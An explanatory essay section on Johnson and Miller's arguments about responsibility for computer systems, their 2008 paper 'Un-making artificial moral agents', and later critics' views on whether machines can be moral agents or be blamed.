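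Even when human decisions caused the harm, it can be hard to say who is to blame. Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any one person. Therac-25 did not learn, so the difficulty had other causes. People were behind every one of these failures, as Johnson would expect, but it is still unclear how to divide the blame among them.

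An organisation can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who gets the blame for not noticing that a medical chatbot has recommended drugs a patient should not have. It uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The hospital's responsibility practice is clear, because a named person must answer for the chatbot, but it is unfair. Johnson says responsibility arrangements result from negotiation, but the nurse probably had little say in this one.

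Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), distinguish two views of responsibility. On the first, certain facts about a person, such as how much control they had, make them responsible, and our practices should follow those facts. On the second, our social practices of holding people responsible make them so. Matthias belongs with the first view, and Johnson's 2014 paper is closer to the second. Oimann and Tollon raise an obvious objection to the second view: young children would not become morally responsible if most people began to hold them responsible. Likewise, the hospital's blaming the nurse would not make the nurse responsible. To say that the hospital has assigned blame wrongly, Johnson needs some standard beyond the assignment itself, and control is the natural candidate.

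She need not demand complete control, though. Drivers don't have complete control of a car on ice, and we still blame them for driving too fast. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which applies Matthias's argument to the law, points out that no user, developer or deployer has complete control of an AI agent, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. But Matthias asked only for "enough control", and a developer who can delay a release or limit what a system may do often has enough control to be responsible for the risk.

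Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) come close to this position in *Artificial agents*. They call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and prefer to discuss "control gaps", where an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have. They propose a duty of moral control. This fits the case against Microsoft well, because the complaint was that the company released Tay without enough control over what it might say.

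Other recent writers still take the gap seriously. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", including Matthias, who think nobody can close the gap, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can deal with it. Johnson and Miller fit neither group neatly, since they deny that the gap is inevitable but want new rules and practices to prevent it.

The hardest case for Johnson and Miller may be a machine whose owner nobody can find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI system that trades shares through bank accounts it controls itself and could keep running for a long time without human oversight. Johnson could say that whoever set it up took the risk and is responsible for it. But if that person is dead or unknown, nobody is left to explain the harm or pay for it. Her landmine example raises the same difficulty, since the mine kills the child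 many years after the battle, when the soldiers who buried it may be dead.

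## How does the dialogue relate to "Un-making artificial moral agents", and what have critics said?

In September 2008, nearly two and a half years after the Dijon meeting, Johnson and Miller published *Un-making artificial moral agents* in *Ethics and Information Technology*. They begin with Floridi and Sanders's article on artificial agents, which they call "seminal", and then argue against it. They think describing computers as moral agents distracts us from the people who make and use them.

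### A word whose meaning had not settled

Luthra, whose thesis summarises the paper, reports that Johnson and Miller find it misleading to ask whether artificial agents can be moral agents. They would rather ask "How should we conceptualize computer systems that behave independently?" Their argument relies on interpretive flexibility, a term from the sociology of technology for the period in which designers, buyers and other groups are still negotiating what a new technology means and how it will be used. These groups try out different versions of it and different ideas of what it is for. They usually agree in the end, and the flexibility ends.

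Luthra illustrates the idea with two cases from other writers. In the 1960s Bob Moog and Don Buchla independently built electronic synthesizers with similar technology. Moog gave his a keyboard, while Buchla used touch-sensitive pads because he didn't want to limit players to the twelve-note scale of an ordinary keyboard. Moog's version won. The other case is the Victorian bicycle, which had one very high wheel and one low one. Worries about safety, and about whether it was proper for women to ride so high up, led makers to change the design.

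Johnson and Miller think the term "artificial agent" was still flexible in this way in 2008. Nobody had settled whether a program that trades shares is an agent, a tool or something that needs a new name. On this view, asking whether it is really a moral agent is a bit like asking in 1965 whether a synthesizer really has a keyboard. The useful question is what people should "make" of such systems. The title seems to play on the same word, suggesting that if people make programs into moral agents partly by describing them that way, they can also un-make them.

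Johnson and Miller recommend keeping computers tethered to people, which means describing computers in relation to their makers and users. They therefore advise against the terms "artificial agent" and "artificial moral agent", partly for political reasons. Luthra quotes them as writing of computer technology that "those who decide about its design and adoption have enormous power".

Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application. The bank could tell the applicant that its lending agent refused, or that the bank refused, using software it had set to reject anyone with less than two years at the same address. Both statements might be true, but the second lets the applicant complain to the bank about the address rule.

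Interpretive flexibility doesn't support this recommendation by itself. If the meaning of "artificial agent" is open, people could just as well settle on treating the programs as agents. The support for tethering comes from the claim that talk of agents hides human power, which would matter even if everyone had agreed on the meaning decades ago. The argument from interpretive flexibility is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's earlier view that computers can never be moral agents, because it is odd to say both that people are still deciding what a thing is and that one of the answers is impossible. She could reply that people may choose to call a machine an agent, but that doing so doesn't give it the freedom that agency requires. Her argument from freedom would then have to succeed without help from interpretive flexibility.

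### The traffic light and the traffic officer

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon reports another argument from the 2008 paper, based on a distinction between scientific and operational models. A scientific model has to match the world. A model of the tides, for example, is wrong if high water comes two hours later than it predicts. An operational model only has to produce a result. A share-trading program can make money without reasoning as any human trader does, and is often more useful because it works differently.

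Johnson and Miller conclude that performing the same task as a person doesn't make a program a moral agent. A traffic light and a traffic officer both direct cars, but they are not morally the same, and treating them as if they were would reduce morality to function.

Floridi and Sanders would probably not be troubled by this, since they set out to judge agents by their observable effects and never said that an email filter thinks like a person. But the example shows a difference in what people do when something goes wrong. A driver whom the officer waves into the path of an ambulance can ask the officer why, while a driver sent there by the light has to ask whoever set the timing. This supports tethering without any theory of what goes on inside the light.

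### From open disagreement to a joint conclusion

The dialogue and the 2008 paper have the same target, Floridi and Sanders's article. *A dialogue on responsibility, moral agency, and IT systems* cites the article, and the later paper starts from it. In 2006 Johnson and Miller said that they were far from agreement on several important points, whereas in 2008 they made a joint recommendation. The dialogue's abstract doesn't describe their differences, so we can't tell from it whether either of them changed their mind in between.

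Johnson and Miller may have been able to write "Un-making artificial moral agents" together without settling what computers are or might become, because the question was now how to describe them. Two people can disagree about whether a program could ever be a moral agent and still agree that it is a bad idea to call programs moral agents now. This is a guess about how the paper came about, but it would explain why the question changed.

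The ideas in the joint paper are mostly close to Johnson's. She had already argued in her 2006 article that thinking of a computer apart from its makers and users leaves out what matters morally. Miller took a different approach in another 2008 article, which he wrote with Grodzinsky and Wolf and which was printed just before the joint paper in the same issue. There, the three hold the designer responsible even for a program that meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They also use "artificial agents" in their title, a term that Johnson and Miller advise against in the joint paper.

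Johnson also stopped avoiding the term. Her later recommendations with Noorman are about "artificial agents", and the word has since become a selling point. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle complain that technology companies and startups promote the idea of AI agents that act with little or no human supervision. Johnson and Miller seem to have lost the argument about the word, through the process of negotiation they described. They have not necessarily lost the argument about power, since people can call a system an "agent" and still name the company behind it. In a related objection, Timaite and Castelle dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual.

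### Does talk of agents hide the people?

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications that counts citations, lists only three citations of the dialogue. Most critics respond instead to the 2008 paper or to Johnson's 2006 article.

Luthra agrees that technology is tethered to people but would keep the vocabulary that Johnson and Miller want to drop. Luthra uses actor-network theory, an approach associated with Bruno Latour in which people and artifacts shape each other. One example in the thesis is the alcohol lock, which stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. A woman who has been drinking may be unable to start the car to escape a violent partner. Luthra argues that treating machines as if they were moral agents makes it easier to notice their moral effects and to work out how much human responsibility their development calls for.

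The alcohol lock shows that an artifact can have moral effects its designers never intended. Johnson already accepts this, which is why she calls computers moral entities. It is less clear what we gain by calling the lock an agent. Luthra points out that Floridi and Sanders's approach would let us suspend a bad email filter straight away and look for the responsible people afterwards. That order is sensible, but car makers recall cars with faulty brakes without treating the cars as moral agents.

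Floridi and Sanders see an advantage in putting less effort into finding a culprit. In a passage that Luthra quotes, they write that we would be "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost". Johnson and Miller fear something close to this. Both sides have a point, because an organisation that insists on finding a guilty human may pick the wrong one, but it may not look for one at all if it can blame its software. Researchers could study which happens more often by describing the same refused loan to two groups of people, using the word "agent" for only one group, and asking each who should answer for the refusal.

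Gunkel makes a broader complaint, that Johnson's position is human-centred and treats technology as nothing more than a tool. This description fits Johnson's claim that computers will always be products of human behaviour, but it fits her account of artifacts less well. According to Tollon, she distinguishes a hammer, which has no specification of a task built into it, from a search engine, which does. Her triad of designer, artifact and user also gives the artifact a larger role than Gunkel's description suggests.

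### Could a computer have its own reasons?

Johnson's former co-author Powers makes the most direct challenge in *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), where he says that his position builds on his work with Johnson but "departs significantly" from it. He describes Johnson and Miller as impressed by how much computers now do, but unwilling to separate them from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them. He thinks that whether a computer could be a moral agent depends instead on whether it can act for reasons of its own.

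Powers defines a moral agent as one that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient, which is close to Johnson's five conditions. In his example, Smith kills Jones with a blunt object. If Smith wanted to kill Jones and swung the object at his head, the killing was Smith's action. If Smith tripped, it probably wasn't, though he may have been careless.

Powers then imagines a computer that contains representations of where Jones is, that Jones is to be killed, and that it should use lethal force. He thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these representations caused Jones's death in the normal running of the program, but not if an electrical surge flipped some switches and the machine killed Jones by accident.

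An obvious objection is that the programmer put the representations there. Powers answers it by distinguishing external from internal intentional states. External states are in the world, in sentences, maps and the shape of a shovel handle, which reflects the size of a human hand. Internal states belong to the one who has them, as Smith's desire to kill Jones belongs to Smith. Powers and Johnson had argued that all artifacts carry their designers' external states. Powers now adds that some computers could also have internal states.

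Powers supports this partly by arguing that we never observe another person's reasons directly. A brain scan might help a neuroscientist explain strange behaviour, but the scan is not the person's reason for acting. We rely on what people say and do, so Powers thinks it unfair to demand that a computer's reasons show up when we inspect its hardware. He asks what evidence could show that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it, and replies that he "can think of none".

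This argument works better as a reply to Johnson's claim that computers can never be moral agents than as a case that any computer is one. The same lack of evidence could be used to defend the claim that a thermostat has reasons, which nobody believes. Powers needs some positive sign that a computer's states are its own. He mentions a self-steering vehicle and a chess program, which Herbert Simon took to have intentions, but a sceptic could say that their goals belong to the people who built them.

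Powers is more convincing when he argues that a computer could have its own reasons and still depend on its makers. A child gets its DNA from its parents and much of its outlook from its upbringing, yet it comes to act for its own reasons. Powers expects that future computers will always depend on their blueprint, but doubts that it will entirely determine them. If he is right, a computer could be both tethered and a moral agent, and Johnson and Miller would need a separate argument that it isn't one. Their practical advice would still hold, because if a soldier had entered the instruction to kill Jones, we would want to know about the soldier whatever we called the machine.

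Tollon criticises a different part of Johnson's view, her appeal to freedom. He says she assumes libertarianism about free will, the view that people act freely and could not do so if earlier causes determined everything they did. Many philosophers reject this view, and Tollon thinks tying moral agency to it brings an apparently endless dispute into the debate about machines. He points to less demanding accounts of autonomy, such as governing oneself or acting without coercion or manipulation. His criticism weakens Johnson's 2006 argument, but tethering doesn't depend on libertarianism. A bank, for example, has power over loan applicants whether or not anyone has free will in the libertarian sense.

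Tollon also doubts that engineers should call their systems autonomous while designing them. Engineers prepare a system, let it run, find a fault, and take it back to fix it, often many times, so the stage that depends on people can't be clearly separated from the stage that doesn't. Tollon is criticizing Johnson and Noorman's vocabulary, but his point also helps Johnson and Miller, because it shows how much human work goes into a system that appears to run by itself.

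### Another change of question

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, think the debate about the conditions for moral agency has stopped being useful. They find that writers use the same terms for different things. Some assume that a moral agent must be capable of responsibility, while others treat moral agency and responsibility as separate. They also doubt that the choice between Johnson's conditions and Floridi and Sanders's matters much in practice, because we judge whether other people have minds by what we can observe. If a machine showed all the same signs, we could treat it as if it were a moral agent without first agreeing on a definition.

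They propose that we instead ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility. They note that we can do this without using the term "moral agent". Suppose a hospital committee is reviewing a wrong dose that a doctor gave on a program's advice. The committee would need to decide whether to treat the program as one of the parties at fault, and whether doing so would make future patients safer or just let somebody escape blame. It could decide both without settling whether the program has mental states.

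Behdadi and Munthe's proposal is very close to what Johnson and Miller did in 2008. Both pairs set aside the question of what machines are and ask what people should do about them. But Behdadi and Munthe don't present their proposal as a continuation of the 2008 paper. They cite that paper among the defences of the view that moral agency requires consciousness. If Luthra's summary is right, this leaves out the part of the paper most like their own proposal.

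Johnson and Miller have already decided that computers should stay tethered, whereas Behdadi and Munthe leave open how much to include them and discuss the possibility of people sharing responsibility with machines. Behdadi and Munthe also suggest that it is better to mistakenly treat something as a moral agent than to exclude a real one. Johnson and Miller worry about the first mistake because it gives people a way to avoid responsibility.

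Johnson and Miller's worry seems better founded for the machines of 2008. Companies and their customers existed, but there was little sign of a program that anyone could wrong by leaving it out. This could change if machines became much more like us.

Behdadi and Munthe also describe what they call the demarcation problem. A test strict enough to keep machines out of our responsibility practices may also exclude some humans who belong in them, and loosening it to include all those humans may let in some machines that don't belong. Tethering avoids part of this problem because it doesn't sort beings by ability. But anyone who defends it needs to explain why being a product of human design should count against a machine that can do everything we ask of a person.

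### Building moral machines and blaming them

Later writers disagreed about whether anyone should build artificial moral agents, here meaning machines that can reason about right and wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that machine ethicists had given inadequate reasons for building them. Formosa and Ryan replied that there are strong reasons to continue, provided developers do so responsibly. Luthra discusses several possible reasons, including preventing harm, understanding human morality better and keeping the public's trust.

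Van Wynsberghe and Robbins count Johnson and Miller's 2008 paper among earlier arguments against developing artificial moral agents. But Johnson and Miller's advice about how to describe machines doesn't settle what engineers should build. A hospital could build a robot that follows moral rules, such as treating the sickest patients first when medicine is scarce, and still describe those rules as the hospital's own. Johnson and Miller would have more reason to object if the hospital told a patient's family that the robot had made a moral decision and that there was nobody else to ask.

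Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask whether it makes sense to extend blame to AI systems that have something like beliefs and goals and can act on them. They don't think these capacities are enough to make a system blameworthy, since toddlers and many animals have them too. Instead they look at what blame does for us. They reject the idea that it is good to make the guilty suffer, and doubt that blame could harm an AI system anyway. But blame can also change how its target behaves, and they argue that it has enough useful functions of this kind to give us some reason to blame AI systems.

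They mean only that there is a reason, which other reasons might outweigh. An obvious one for Johnson and Miller is that customers who get into the habit of blaming the software may stop blaming the company. It is also unclear whether we need blame to change what a program does. Someone who marks an unwanted message as junk changes an email filter's behaviour without blaming it.

In a separate paper, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte go further, arguing that AI systems can be blameworthy in one sense because their behaviour can show the quality of their will. In people, this roughly means that our actions can show how much we care about others. A share-trading program that ruined small investors to make a profit might seem to show indifference to them, but Johnson and Miller would ask who had told it to pursue profit.
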